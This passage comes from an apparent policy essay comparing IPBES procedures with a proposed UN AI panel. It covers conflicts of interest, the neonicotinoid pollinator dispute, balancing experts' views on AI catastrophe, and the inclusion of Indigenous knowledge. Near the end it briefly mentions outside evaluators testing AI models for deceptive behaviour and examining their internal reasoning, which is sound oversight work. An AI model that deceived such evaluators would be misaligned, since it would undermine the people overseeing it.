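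The gaps have persisted. IPBES's *Report on the review of the Platform* (2019), by an external team, again found problems of gender, geography and discipline, especially in the social sciences. In *Midterm review under the rolling work programme up to 2030*, Stott, Tshidada and colleagues (2025) reported that 24 of the Expert Panel's 25 members had a background in natural science and 17 were men. The Bureau had one woman among its ten members. In their survey, which had 195 valid responses, 89% of respondents thought IPBES scientifically independent and credible. Only around 60% agreed that it selected experts in a transparent, balanced and inclusive way, and fewer still were satisfied with the place of the social sciences and humanities. Few responses came from the Pacific islands, and the sample was small, so the differences between these percentages matter more than their exact values.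 Indigenous authors are also scarce, for reasons that go beyond selection.

The UN Panel on AI instead let people apply in their own right, and about 65 did so for each seat, compared with about three nominees for each place in IPBES's first call (1,106 for 330 places). With so many applicants, the UN could hardly blame any imbalance on a shortage of candidates, and it did appoint nearly as many women as men. But an IPBES assessment has roughly 80 to 150 experts on a single subject, whereas the UN Panel's forty members have to cover everything from chip design to labour law. A discipline left out when the members were chosen is therefore likely to be missing altogether, unless they bring in outside contributors.

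### Conflicts and biases

IPBES's *Conflict of interest policy and implementation procedures* sets different rules for strong views and financial interests, though either might lead an author to write a slanted chapter. A fisheries biologist who has campaigned for years against trawling therefore falls under different rules from one who owns a share in a trawler.

A conflict of interest is any current interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity in their work for IPBES, or create an unfair advantage for any person or organisation. A bias is a strongly held view on an issue. Someone who believes they are right and does not stand to gain personally may have a bias, but does not necessarily have a conflict. An expert has a *potential* conflict if the circumstances could lead a reasonable person to question their objectivity, so an expert can have one without having done anything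 wrong.

Bias and conflicts of interest also have different remedies. The Expert Panel handles bias by choosing authors and reviewers with a balance of perspectives. A conflict of interest goes to a committee of nine: three Bureau members, one person from each of the five UN regions and a lawyer from the organisation that hosts the secretariat. An expert who does not resolve the conflict, for example by selling shares or staying out of the relevant discussions, cannot take part. Balancing authors with opposing interests would not work, because two authors with shares in rival pesticide makers would both gain if the report were too lenient on pesticides.

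An AI panel needs to distinguish strong opinions from financial interests, because nearly everyone qualified to serve on it has expressed a view in public. Bengio, for example, signed a 2023 statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, while other researchers have called such fears a distraction. Disqualifying people for strong opinions would force the panel to recruit experts who had never thought hard about its main question. But if a salary counted as just another perspective, an AI company could claim a seat by arguing that the panel lacked its point of view.

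Some cases fall in between. A professor may get grants or computing time from an AI company. A charity director may depend on donors who give because they fear a catastrophe. IPBES asks about research funding and seats on the boards of advocacy groups, but does not automatically treat either as a conflict. An AI panel should ask both the professor and the director the same questions.

The IPBES policy has two weaknesses that would matter more in AI. It covers only current interests, so a researcher who has left a company but kept the shares must declare them, but one who hopes to be hired next year doesn't have to say so. The forms are also confidential, so readers cannot find out from IPBES whether a chapter's author has a stake in its conclusions. The secretariat destroys the forms five years after the person's role ends.

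### The pollination dispute

IPBES faced this problem in its first thematic assessment, on pollinators. Beekeepers, scientists and manufacturers had long argued over whether neonicotinoids, a class of insecticide that Bayer and Syngenta both sold, were killing bees. The 62 experts IPBES named in 2014 included Christian Maus, a Bayer employee, and Helen Thompson, a Syngenta employee. IPBES's official list, *Experts*, shows both as lead authors nominated by CropLife International, the pesticide industry's trade association. The order of the list suggests that Thompson's team wrote about the causes of pollinator decline, including pesticides.

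*Biodiversity reports need author rules* (Hochkirch, McGowan and Van Der Sluijs, 2014) raised the matter in the journal *Nature* that December. *Pollinator assessment* (Larigauderie, 2015) gave the IPBES response there five weeks later. *First thematic assessment on pollination* (Duperray, Hrabanski and Oubenal, 2017) reports that scientists were split. Many saw a conflict of interest that endangered the credibility of IPBES. Others thought the two brought a different kind of knowledge, or would help spread the findings inside their companies.

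The Plenary adopted the conflict policy in January 2015, the month of the reply. A draft had gone to the first Plenary two years earlier, so the dispute did not prompt the policy. But IPBES had chosen its authors before the policy was final. The two might have stayed even under that policy. Experts must disclose their employment as a financial interest, but no rule bars company staff, and the committee could have accepted a promise to keep out of the passages on pesticides.

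Both names are still on the official list. Maus also helped with the chapter on responses to pollinator decline, which covers pesticide regulation and bans. *The assessment report on pollinators, pollination and food production* (Potts, Imperatriz-Fonseca and Ngo, 2016) credits him in that chapter as a contributing author, "Christian Maus (Germany)". IPBES prints an author's country there but not their employer, so a reader would have to look him up to learn that he worked for Bayer.

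It is harder to establish whether this affected the text. Gérard Arnold compared the first draft with the scientific literature in a 2021 article, which Université Paris-Saclay's *The first version of the IPBES report in question* summarises. He found the draft section on pesticides incomplete and biased in many places, and thought it played down the risks, particularly those of neonicotinoids. Outside reviewers then got much of it corrected, though in his view some key points stayed unchanged. This is one scientist's reading of a disputed literature. Even if the draft was skewed, the company scientists may not have been responsible, since Thompson's team had nine other authors. Still, a reasonable person could suspect that they were, which is the standard IPBES set for itself.

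The members of the UN biodiversity convention endorsed the assessment's key messages. According to the IPBES page on the work of Potts and colleagues, it also inspired national pollinator strategies in France, Brazil, South Korea and elsewhere. IPBES evidently saw no need to keep companies out, because its team for the later business assessment also included people from the private sector. But the pollination report had protections that an AI panel may lack. The company scientists were two among 62, and outsiders reviewed the drafts twice and caught at least some of the faults. The UN Panel has no set procedure for outside review.

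### Company staff as authors or as witnesses

IPBES could have filled both seats from universities without losing much. An AI panel that did the same would lose more, because a handful of companies employ many of the people who know how the most capable systems work and fail.

The two AI bodies handle conflicts of interest differently. The UN screened its Panel's candidates before the General Assembly appointed them, and the limit of two members per affiliation stops one company from dominating. It doesn't stop an industry from doing so, since twenty companies with two members each could in theory fill every seat. The International AI Safety Report separates people by role and includes people from industry among its reviewers, so a company scientist can point out a mistake in a draft but has no say in whether the writers accept the correction. But much depends on the chair, who picks the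 writers, whereas at IPBES a committee of 25 chooses them.

Excluding all company staff would be the simplest rule to enforce, and anyone could check it against a list of employers. But the panel would lose people who could tell it that a published test no longer reflects how companies train their systems. The rule would also cover only the most visible interest, employment. It would bar a salaried junior engineer but admit a professor with a large shareholding, unless the panel also had a rule about investments.

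Letting company staff be authors if they disclose their interests would bring their knowledge into the drafting, where it is most useful, but would also give them power over the findings. For the chapter on responses, Potts and colleagues report that the lead and coordinating lead authors chose the confidence terms, the fixed phrases used to rate the evidence, by consensus. One lead author can therefore hold out for a weaker phrase, and readers would see only the phrase. Company authors would also see draft findings months before competitors and regulators did, which comes close to the unfair advantage in the IPBES definition of a conflict of interest. Disclosure does not remove either problem, and if it is made on a confidential form, readers do not learn of the conflict.

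Under the remaining rule, company staff give evidence and review drafts but do not write or vote. The pollination assessment is a small precedent. An appendix to its chapter on responses lists people the authors consulted, including a Syngenta employee who supplied material on the company's own pollinator project. The entry gives her name, her employer and the section that used the material, which is more than the chapter tells readers about Maus. The UN Panel also used companies' disclosures as evidence for its September brief.

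This rule also has drawbacks. A witness chooses what to mention, and authors who have never worked in a company may not know what to ask, though outside evaluators who work inside AI companies can help with that. Review takes time too. In the survey by Stott and colleagues, 73% of all respondents rated the IPBES review process as effective, but only 56% of the closely involved authors and fellows did. One complaint was the lack of time to deal with comments, and a panel that writes an annual report would have even less time.

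The witness rule nevertheless seems the best default for an AI panel, at least for findings about the risks of a company's own products. It lets the panel draw on most of what company staff know without giving them a vote. To make it work, the panel would have to publish each company's comments next to the authors' replies, with names and employers, and say when a company declined to answer a question. IPBES already publishes comments and replies after each assessment, though Stott and colleagues found them so hard to locate that reviewers often did not know how their comments had been handled. For subjects in which a company has little at stake, the panel could let the company's staff contribute signed technical passages.

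### Balancing members by their view of catastrophe

Neither IPBES nor the UN Panel has a rule for balancing members by how likely they think a catastrophe is, though an AI panel might be expected to have one if balance is the remedy for bias. IPBES asks for a balance of perspectives in general, and the UN resolution calls for a mix of disciplines.

The main reason to choose a mixed team is that the membership can determine the result. Suppose ten members must each estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe this century. Seven say 1% and three say 30%, so the median is 1%. If the selectors had picked three members who say 1% and seven who say 30%, the median would be 30%. The starting mix matters less when there is plenty of evidence, because members' estimates move closer together. There is little evidence on catastrophic risk, so the choice of members nearly determines the answer. People who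 distrust the result will look at the membership first, as critics did in 2014. A mixed team should also produce better drafts, because members who disagree with an argument are more likely to notice papers it leaves out.

But equal numbers would not be neutral. With five members of each sort, the usual convention puts the median at 15.5%, a figure that none of the ten believes. Equal seats would also suggest that experts or the evidence support the two positions equally, which may be false. A climate panel that gave half its seats to people who deny that humans are warming the planet would misinform its readers. A panel could try to match the proportions among AI experts, but it would first have to decide who counts as an expert. People who study catastrophic risk for a living probably worry about it more than other computer scientists do, partly because worry led them to the subject.

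Quotas could also harden opinions. A member who holds a seat as a sceptic has a reason to remain one, even after an incident that would otherwise change their mind. Candidates might exaggerate their views to fit a vacancy. The labels are also crude, since someone may think that terrorists are likely to misuse AI but that a system is very unlikely to escape human control. The UN Panel also has too few seats to fill every category. Five UN regions, two genders, four broad disciplines and three levels of concern make 120 combinations, three times the number of seats. IPBES has struggled with a simpler grid for a decade, despite having far more authors.

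On balance the objections to quotas are stronger, though a panel whose members all agreed about the risk of catastrophe would be worse than one with quotas. A panel can guard against that without assigning anyone to a camp. Before drafting begins, members could privately record their estimates and reasons, and the panel could publish the range of estimates without names. If a serious position had no defender, the panel would bring in a contributor who held it.

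An AI panel could also borrow the role of review editor from IPBES, where most chapters have two. Review editors must check how the authors handle comments, make sure that the text reflects genuine controversies, and report in writing to the Expert Panel, but they cannot impose changes. The AI panel could give each chapter that depends on catastrophic risk two review editors who disagree about that risk. If both think the chapter treats their side fairly, readers have some reason to trust it, whatever the authors believe.

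## How IPBES brings in Indigenous and local knowledge

Many of the authors who gather evidence for IPBES are natural scientists who know how to find and judge a journal article, but people know a great deal about nature that has never appeared in one. Tengö, Brondizio and colleagues (2014), in *Connecting Diverse Knowledge Systems for Enhanced Ecosystem Governance*, point out that in many regions the people who use an ecosystem may be the only ones who know how to manage it. Scientists can also build on such knowledge. In Guatemala, Maya Q'anjob'al communities traditionally hunt birds and dragonflies during migration, so they know when the migration peaks. Hill, Adem and colleagues, in *Working with indigenous, local and scientific knowledge in assessments of nature*, report that scientists used this knowledge in their own surveys and confirmed a dramatic fall in numbers.

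### Why such knowledge is hard to assess

Much Indigenous and local knowledge does not come as numbers. In June 2018, Arctic Indigenous representatives met IPBES authors in Helsinki to discuss a draft of the Global Assessment. In its record of the meeting, IPBES (2023) gives an example from the Inuit Circumpolar Council, which represents Inuit from several countries. Someone who asks a walrus hunter about walruses will hear about the thickness of the ice, the ocean currents, and changes in the animals' stomachs, blood and meat. They will also hear about the young man who brings home his first walrus and gives it to an elder, because the hunters see their own health and that of the walrus as connected. An author who needed a population estimate would not get one from this answer. The participants did not object to numbers, and said that Indigenous peoples use them together with many other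 kinds of observation.

Much of this knowledge is also oral. Assessment authors have to cite sources that readers can check, so they can't cite a conversation, song or dance unless somebody has recorded it. According to IIED's *Engaging meaningfully with Indigenous Knowledges to transform IPCC assessments* (2026), which draws on interviews with nine IPCC and IPBES authors, this often keeps Indigenous knowledge out of climate assessments. IPCC authors rely mainly on peer-reviewed papers, so they may be unable to use Indigenous knowledge even when they think it is important.

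Indigenous and local knowledge also tends to be tied to particular places, while IPBES reports on whole continents. An elder may know one river in great detail and have no view on the next. There are exceptions. Hill and colleagues mention Indigenous knowledge of species that migrate across the Americas, and the "dreaming tracks" of Aboriginal Australians, which cross their continent.

A further difficulty is ownership. Many communities have rules about who may hold a piece of knowledge, and when and with whom they may share it, whereas scientists who publish a result offer it to everyone. IIED notes that these rules often conflict with the commitment of IPBES and the IPCC to open data.

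### Setting knowledge systems side by side

The most obvious way to include local knowledge in a scientific report is to test it scientifically and keep whatever passes, which Tengö and colleagues call integration. In one of their examples, researchers tested in the laboratory whether traditional fishing poisons could help control invasive fish. The researchers found that such testing can be respectful and even empowering. But science judges local knowledge and not the reverse, and the test may measure the wrong thing. A laboratory can establish whether a plant extract kills fish, but it can't do much with an account of how the fish, the river and people's duties towards both fit together. An author who kept only what passed the test would lose that account, even if it were sound.

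Co-production avoids this because scientists and community members do everything together, from choosing the question to checking the answer. Some wildlife monitoring programmes work this way. But co-production takes years of contact, and IPBES authors are volunteers who do no primary research.

Tengö and colleagues propose something in between, which they call the multiple evidence base. Authors set the different knowledge systems side by side, and the people within each system judge its claims, mainly by their own standards. Communities check claims by running experiments, asking other experts among them for review, and cross-examining the claims collectively. Each generation also tests what the last one taught it.

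The work has three phases. Scientists and knowledge holders first define the problem together. They then assemble what each side knows into what Tengö and colleagues call an "enriched picture", and finally they analyse that picture jointly and look for gaps. If the systems agree, everyone can be more confident in the conclusion. Often each has something that the other lacks, as in these case studies from their article:

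| Subject | What local people contributed | What scientists contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Arctic sea ice | Fine detail, and memories that go further back | Regional and global coverage over a shorter period |
| Wildlife harvests in Canada and New Zealand | Long periods, larger samples, extreme events | Precise quantities and better tests of causes |
| Land use on South Africa's Wild Coast | History, and how different causes of change interact | Processes that are hard to see, such as the effect of atmospheric change on plants |
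| Reindeer grazing in northern Sweden | Whole landscapes over long periods | Detailed studies of small areas over short periods |

These cases are favourable because Tengö and colleagues picked clear examples from the scientific literature, and scientists had led most of the projects. In another case, on fish off British Columbia, the researchers combined what fishers, fishery managers and scientists knew and found no contradictions.

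Contradictory claims are harder to handle. Suppose hunters report fewer geese on a marsh and an aerial survey finds more. Both claims are about the same geese, and telling a minister that each is valid by its own standards will not help much in setting a hunting quota. Tengö and colleagues allow people to check claims across knowledge systems, as long as the checking goes both ways. Assessment authors would ask whether the survey plane flew in the wrong week as readily as whether the hunters had moved to a poorer spot. Often the two sides will turn out to have looked at different places or years. If they did not, the assessment authors should report the contradiction openly.

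Some other disagreements could not be settled by any survey. A botanist and a farming family can probably agree on how many kinds of crop grow in the family's garden, but they may give quite different accounts of why the plants grow where they do and what their placement means. Tengö and colleagues also warn that an apparent conflict over evidence may be a conflict over policy. If the hunters distrust the survey because they expect to lose their quota as a result, a better survey may not help.

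The multiple evidence base approach calls for evaluating claims "primarily", not exclusively, within each knowledge system. The qualifier matters because exclusive evaluation would shield any claim, whether a scientist's or an elder's, from correction by outsiders. As worded, the approach mostly settles who judges a claim first.

Maria Tengö later compared the process to weaving, which she said "allows each thread to maintain its integrity" (Stockholm Resilience Centre, *Towards solving a key puzzle in the IPBES*, 2017). By then she and her colleagues divided the work into five tasks. People mobilise their knowledge by putting it into a form they can share, translate it for one another, negotiate over differences, synthesise the results and apply them.

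### The approach of 2017, step by step

In March 2017 the Plenary adopted IPBES's *Approach to recognizing and working with indigenous and local knowledge* (2017), which sets out procedures for much of this. IPBES had already tried the approach in the pollination assessment and in preparing the four regional assessments.

The procedure begins at scoping with three broad suggested questions, which authors adapt to their subject: what Indigenous peoples and local communities contribute to looking after nature, what undermines those contributions, and which policies would strengthen them. Communities may well have questions of their own, so IPBES is supposed to consult them online and, where it can afford to, at a dialogue workshop, where knowledge holders discuss and criticise an assessment with its authors.

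The three suggested questions cover how communities help nature and what gets in their way, but not whether a local practice ever does harm. Hill and colleagues, several of whom have worked for IPBES, say that both science and local knowledge include practices that damage ecosystems. An author who kept strictly to the suggested questions could miss these damaging practices.

Each assessment then gets a liaison group, made up of the chapter authors who have relevant expertise. The group draws up the detailed questions, brings together the evidence and checks that every chapter reflects it. IPBES distinguishes three kinds of people. A reindeer herder who knows her own people's pastures is a knowledge holder. An Indigenous person who knows the issues facing communities across a region is an Indigenous and local knowledge expert, and may be a knowledge holder too. An anthropologist from elsewhere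 who has studied herding is an expert *on* Indigenous and local knowledge, and can summarise what herders have said but has no standing to speak for them.

Besides journals, the literature search can include community reports, maps, documentaries, artwork, and recordings of songs, dances and ceremonies, provided that the material is accessible and authors can cite it. IPBES also issues an open call for contributions. According to IIED, people have been able to respond with manuscripts, posters and audio recordings.

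That still leaves out knowledge nobody has recorded. IPBES works with available knowledge and leaves the gathering of new material to partner organisations, but its dialogue workshops partly fill this gap. The organisers write up what participants said, the Indigenous collaborators check the text, and IPBES publishes it. An author can then cite a herder's remark from the report as grey literature (material published outside journals), although the written version will have lost some of its context.

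Hill and colleagues recommend holding workshops on a community's own territory, planning them with the hosts from the start, and following the community's customs on who may share what. Maps, drawings and seasonal calendars help because a hunter and a modeller can both point at them. In IIED's interviews, authors said that taking part in ceremonies and hearing spoken feedback were transformative.

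Communities also help review the drafts, online and at further workshops. This lets them see how the authors have interpreted their knowledge and object to any mistakes.

Throughout, IPBES commits to seeking free, prior and informed consent, meaning that a community agrees voluntarily and with full information before anyone uses its knowledge. The approach adds "as appropriate", which leaves authors some room to decide when consent is necessary. It also rules out activities that would prejudice the internationally recognised rights of Indigenous peoples. Real consent includes the right to refuse, and Hill and colleagues describe a Canadian research project on coastal life in which communities had that right. They say it led to richer ideas and more relevant research. Seeking consent can take a long time, since a community may need to consult elders, families and others. On the Daly River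 in Australia, researchers gave Aboriginal community members enough time to decide whether and how to take part, and the partnership later documented in detail what the river means to Ngan'gi speakers.

The last step is to take the results back to the communities. After the pollination assessment, participants in a dialogue at Hin Lad Nai, an Indigenous village in northern Thailand, went over its main messages again. Hosts and visitors talked while walking the village's land so they could see what they were discussing. More recently, IPBES (2025) produced a summary of its transformative change assessment for Indigenous peoples and local communities.

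IPBES still works in much the same way, and IPBES (2023) reviews how well the procedure performs. The transformative change assessment had a liaison group and guiding questions for each chapter. IPBES is now preparing an assessment of how to monitor biodiversity, for which authors and community members first met in Montreal in late 2024 (*Report of the first Indigenous and local knowledge dialogue workshop*, IPBES 2025).

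### The Global Assessment of 2019

The approach was new when IPBES applied it to the Global Assessment, which had its own questions about local knowledge. Some covered the whole assessment and others particular chapters, and IPBES published them all in the supplementary material.

The assessment's activities included a workshop in Budapest for authors and other experts on local knowledge, an online call for contributions, and dialogues and consultations in Kenya, the United States, Canada and Finland (IPBES, 2019). The UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, an advisory body, formally endorsed the strategy for consulting communities.

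The dialogues varied widely. IPBES organised one with the secretariat of the UN biodiversity convention, which brought together six authors and 24 community representatives from all regions of the world. At a conference in Halifax, Canada, in May 2018, authors gave a fifteen-minute presentation to 50 or 60 people, who then split into groups. One of the questions, according to IPBES's *Global Assessment ILK event at the IUCN Communities, Conservation and Livelihoods Conference*, was how communities could use the assessment once it came out. IPBES lists the Halifax conference among its dialogue and consultation activities, but few attendees can have had time to contribute much knowledge.

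### Two days in Helsinki

The Arctic dialogue went far deeper, with 23 participants and two days of discussion, timed to coincide with the outside review of the second draft. IPBES lists eight Indigenous participants, among them Inuit, Sámi, Aleut and Russian representatives. Ten more people came from IPBES, and five from Finnish ministries and research bodies. The group went through the draft chapter by chapter, with an author presenting and an Indigenous participant chairing.

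The organisers planned to turn the record of the meeting into comments for the outside review. This was probably the most useful part of the plan, because authors can forget a conversation but have to answer a formal review comment, even if they reject it.

Some comments concerned missing sources. IPBES had found little data from the far north. Participants replied that Indigenous organisations had published a good deal, much of it online, and named dozens of reports. They also pointed to a large literature in Russian, which IPBES had used in its assessment of Europe and Central Asia but not in the global one.

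Other comments challenged the measures in the draft. Surveys of food security often ask whether people have missed any meals, but an Inuit family with a full freezer may answer no and still feel food insecure if the freezer contains no whale or other traditional food. Similarly, governments were on course to meet the international target for the area they protect, but that figure leaves out the people whom protection harms. The Nenets, reindeer herders in northern Russia, faced plans in 2016 for a national park on their territory and were treated as poachers. They negotiated an agreement to help monitor and control the protected area, with benefits for polar bears, walruses and nesting birds.

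Participants disagreed about the Arctic Council, where Indigenous organisations sit alongside foreign ministers. Some recommended it as a model for other regions, while others objected that these organisations have no vote and mostly respond to other people's plans. The authors also faced conflicting demands about whether to put prices on nature. Indigenous participants stressed the drawbacks, while one author said that the lack of an economic valuation was among governments' biggest criticisms of the assessment.

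In their closing points, the Indigenous participants said the assessment's framework limited what they could contribute, and they asked to be involved from scoping onwards. The chapters and their headings already existed by June 2018. One complaint was that authors kept putting Indigenous knowledge into a separate box. The participants also wrote that they need science, and that science and Indigenous knowledge should work together.

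### What the knowledge added

The assessment's best-known finding from local knowledge concerns indicators, the signs by which people judge whether nature is doing well or badly. Of the local indicators that Indigenous peoples and local communities had developed and used, 72% showed a deterioration in the nature on which they depend, according to Newsroom24x7's *Scale of Loss of Nature*, which reprints IPBES's press material. The participants in Helsinki gave examples of how such indicators differ from the usual ones:

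| Subject | Usual scientific or official indicator | What Arctic Indigenous observers also look at |
|---|---|---|
| Salmon | Population size and its changes | Scales, smell, taste, texture and behaviour of the fish; taste of the water; plants on the bank |
| Walrus | Population size | Ice thickness, currents, condition of stomach, blood and meat |
| Food security | Missed meals | Access to traditional food, and power over decisions about it |
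| State of nature generally | Number of species, area protected | Loss of language, land tenure, traditional occupations |

The 72% figure is the share of indicators that show a decline, with a slight worsening counted the same as a collapse. It does not mean that nature has declined by 72%, or in 72% of places. The indicators are also not a random sample. Researchers may be more likely to visit communities that are in trouble, and people may be more likely to talk about a fish that has vanished than one that is still common. Still, the scientific evidence in the assessment also shows an overall decline, and the people who reported these indicators used different signs and mostly did not rely on the same surveys. Under the multiple evidence base, this agreement is a reason for more confidence.

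Nature is generally declining less rapidly on land that Indigenous peoples manage than on other land. This is compatible with the previous finding, which compares the present with the past rather than one kind of land with another. Indigenous peoples own, manage, use or occupy at least a quarter of the world's land, including about 35% of the area under formal protection. The slower decline does not prove that their management is the cause, because some of this land is remote from roads and markets. But a government that wanted to slow the loss of nature would have reason to ask what people there do differently.

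Local knowledge is likely to add more on some topics, such as food and the monitoring of remote areas, than on others, such as climate regulation and global scenarios. This depends largely on what people can observe. People who hunt, fish and herd are outdoors in all seasons in places that scientists visit for a few weeks, if at all. In parts of Russia, herders noticed that reindeer meat tasted different, and tests found high levels of heavy metals and other pollutants. Nobody yet knew whether the cause was climate change, a mine or something else. Scientists knew where to look because of the herders, but they needed laboratory tests to identify the pollutants.

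People can observe much less of how nature regulates the climate. A family can see that the ice on its river forms later than it used to, but not how much carbon the surrounding forest removes from the air.

The difficulty with scenarios is partly cultural. Global modellers describe several possible futures in numbers and compare them. At the Helsinki meeting, participants said that many adult Inuit will join a scenario workshop but many elders will not, because they distinguish between predicting the future and looking after one's responsibilities now. Makivik, an Inuit corporation in Canada, has a hundred-year plan, but it is mainly about how to act today. Sámi speakers may add "if you live, and if you are well" to any statement about the future. These people routinely plan for their grandchildren, but what they say doesn't fit into a model that takes a growth rate for 2050 as an input.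 Participants suggested that storytelling might suit them better. IPBES (2025) has since reported on a dialogue workshop devoted to scenarios.

### Keeping a local finding local

A global assessment has to describe the world as a whole, usually by combining results from many places. Doing this with local knowledge can destroy the information it contains. The draft of the Global Assessment showed that food production had increased worldwide. Participants in Helsinki responded that the Canadian North had a problem of food insecurity, partly because the climate and habitat had changed and people were spending less time on the land. Averaging would not reconcile these findings, because the first is about tonnes of food on the planet and the second is about whether people in a certain region can get the food they need.

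Under the 2017 approach, authors should therefore balance large-scale synthesis with "a rich illustration of cases from different parts of the world". To do this, an author reports a local finding as local, describes the people and setting it came from, and puts it beside the global trend. Readers can then see that the trend holds overall but fails in a particular region, and why.

Authors can also compare cases without averaging them. For pollinators, they collected examples of communities whose customs protect bees and other species, and looked for recurring themes. If communities on three continents all protect nesting places in the forest, an author can say that the practice occurs widely. Finding out how common it is, or how much it helps, would need a different kind of study.

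Reported cases can mislead because somebody has to choose them. Readers can remember a striking story from one valley better than a trend from a thousand surveys, and an author who wants to praise or blame a policy can usually find a case that fits. The authors in Helsinki were aware of this. They said that for every paper showing good results when communities and governments manage land jointly, others showed that inequalities could increase, and that their chapter should reflect both. A case can show that something happens and how it works in one place, but authors who use it should say whether they know of others that turned out differently.

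## Limits of the Indigenous knowledge procedures, and unpublished knowledge about AI

In 2022 the Plenary asked the IPBES task force on Indigenous and local knowledge to review how well this work was going, and IPBES published the results in August 2023. The task force surveyed community members who had taken part in IPBES activities, and people who had written for the Global Assessment or the two assessments finished in 2022. It received 16 replies from community members and 18 from authors, some of them incomplete.

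With so few replies, the survey can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. People who had given up on IPBES, or had never heard of it, were unlikely to answer. The task force was also evaluating its own work, and seven of the 29 respondents it thanks by name helped compile or review the report. The complaints in the survey are therefore more credible than the praise, because they came from people with some reason to be favourable and because authors and community members named many of the same faults.

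### What the review found

IPBES listed the methods each assessment used, counting only workshops of at least a day that IPBES had organised for that assessment. It also counted the sentences in each summary for policymakers that were specifically about Indigenous peoples, local communities or their knowledge. The last column shows that count divided by the length of the summary.

| Assessment | Community dialogue at scoping | Liaison group | Dialogue workshops | Call for contributions | Sentences per 1,000 words |
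|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollinators, 2016 | No | No | 1 | No | 2.2 |
| Four regional assessments, 2018 | No | No | 1–2 each | No | 1.6–2.4 |
| Land degradation, 2018 | No | No | 0 | No | 1.5 |
| Global Assessment, 2019 | No | Yes | 1 | Yes | 2.9 |
| Sustainable use of wild species, 2022 | Yes | Yes | 3 | Yes | 5.5 |
| Diverse values, 2022 | Yes | Yes | 3 | Yes | 3.9 |

IPBES clearly added steps over time. Both assessments finished in 2022 consulted communities at the scoping stage, as the participants in Helsinki had wanted. The sentence counts are weaker evidence of progress. The land degradation team held no workshops and issued no call, yet its summary has nearly as many counted sentences for its length as the summary from the African team, which held a workshop. The counts also depend on an assessment's subject, because an assessment of hunting, fishing and gathering will mention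 the people who do these things. Nobody can tell from a count whether a community would recognise its knowledge in the sentences.

Authors rated the dialogue workshops highest of all the methods. They gave middling ratings to the call for contributions, the use of unpublished and informal material, and the recruitment of Indigenous authors, and rated the use of songs, poems and artworks lower. Four of the fifteen who answered the question about the call did not know how well it had worked. In-person discussion seems to have worked better than any method that required authors to find time for unfamiliar material afterwards.

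The respondents' complaints mostly concerned the author teams. Authors from outside the communities usually interpreted Indigenous knowledge through scientific frameworks, and community members felt forced to explain it in scientific language, at the risk of misrepresenting it. Authors who worked with this knowledge often had to justify their methods to colleagues on the same chapter. This was extra work for volunteers, and IPBES thought it might discourage Indigenous authors in particular.

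Few Indigenous people applied to be authors. The working language is English, much of the work is quantitative, and many candidates have no employer who would pay for their time. IPBES also does not fund travel for experts from the UN's Western group of states. This rule applies to a Sámi reindeer herder from northern Norway as well as to a professor in Oslo, for whom it may be reasonable.

Because only a few people in each chapter team handled this knowledge, they could not always process the submissions that IPBES had invited, and some contributions did not enter the assessment systematically. Workshop participants often could not find out whether or how authors had used what they said. This weakens the consent process for the workshops, which respondents thought was very well developed, because people who consent to a use of their knowledge need some way to learn how it was used.

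Some respondents suggested giving Indigenous and local knowledge its own chapter or assessment. This would let contributors choose their methods without defending them to a modeller, but participants in Helsinki had complained about this kind of separation. Another suggestion was that at least one of the people running each chapter should have the relevant expertise, which would avoid that problem.

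### Critics from inside the assessments

In *Making room for meaningful inclusion of Indigenous and local knowledge*, Huambachano, Nemogá Soto and Mwampamba (2025) describe their experience on the "ILK Team" for one chapter of the values assessment. They are Indigenous scholars and ILK experts from the Global South. They credit IPBES with significant steps and think including communities improved the assessment, but they ask future assessments to actively involve communities and their knowledge systems. Two of the three had also answered the 2023 survey, so their article partly repeats evidence that IPBES already had. The article is nevertheless informative because the values assessment used every method in the table, and people who worked on it still saw a need for more meaningful inclusion.

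Other authors wanted communities to influence decisions as well. In *Inclusion in body and mind*, Subramanian, Kelemen and colleagues (2025) reflect on the values assessment's chapter about putting diverse values into policy, and call for "full participation" in decisions about nature. IPBES can do only part of this, since it does not decide matters such as who may fish where. Its Plenary does decide what goes into the summaries for governments, and community respondents gave the Plenary their lowest rating for participation.

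In the Wageningen doctoral thesis *Advancing the Inclusion of Indigenous and Local Knowledge in Policy*, Ayaviri Matuk van Maurik (2020) urged environmental scientists to communicate with communities and "not just with governments". Since the Global Assessment, IPBES has produced documents specifically for communities. Survey respondents found such documents very useful but doubted that completed assessments reached many people locally. IPBES has found it easier to add workshops and summaries than to change who writes the chapters.

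### Who has unpublished knowledge about AI

An AI panel would also miss a lot if it read only published papers. The people who have the missing knowledge fall into at least four groups in very different positions.

Company staff see how models behave during training and inside the company, often long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the incident involving Hugging Face, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. An outsider with access only to the model cannot examine the company's monitoring or procedures.

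Outside evaluators see some of this unpublished knowledge under contract. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. Incident responders, who repair systems after an attack, know what an AI agent did to a particular server, but they may work for a hospital or a government department that does not want to reveal its weaknesses.

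The fourth group is users, especially those who speak languages in which developers do little testing. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that evaluation expertise and multilingual data are concentrated where companies build AI. Most countries depend on systems that they cannot inspect or audit. Suppose a nurse in northern Nigeria notices that a chatbot warns about a dangerous drug combination in English but not in Hausa. She may be among the first people to know, but she has no journal to publish in. She is in a similar position to the herders who noticed that their reindeer meat tasted different. She can tell testers where to look, and they can measure how often the warning is missing.

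### Consent for communities, disclosure for companies

For users like the nurse, an AI panel could use the IPBES procedure almost unchanged. It could hold workshops in the users' own language, ask for consent before using what they said, and report back to them. Users can also lose by taking part, because a company could turn a community's recordings or examples into training data and sell the resulting product back to that community.

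The analogy does not hold for AI companies themselves. Indigenous communities need the right to refuse consent because outsiders have often taken their knowledge and profited from it. An AI company is in nearly the opposite position, because it may gain by withholding evidence about its own product while other people bear much of the risk. If a panel gave companies the same right, those with the worst results would have the most reason to use it, so companies should have a duty to disclose instead.

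That duty has limits, because instructions for exploiting an unrepaired security flaw would help criminals, and details of an efficient training method might help competitors build dangerous systems sooner. The second argument is hard to judge because the same secrecy also protects profits. But both are arguments against making the evidence public, and a company could still show it to a few readers bound by confidentiality. The company might resist even this if the readers came from a body like the UN Panel, whose members include American, Chinese and Russian nationals.

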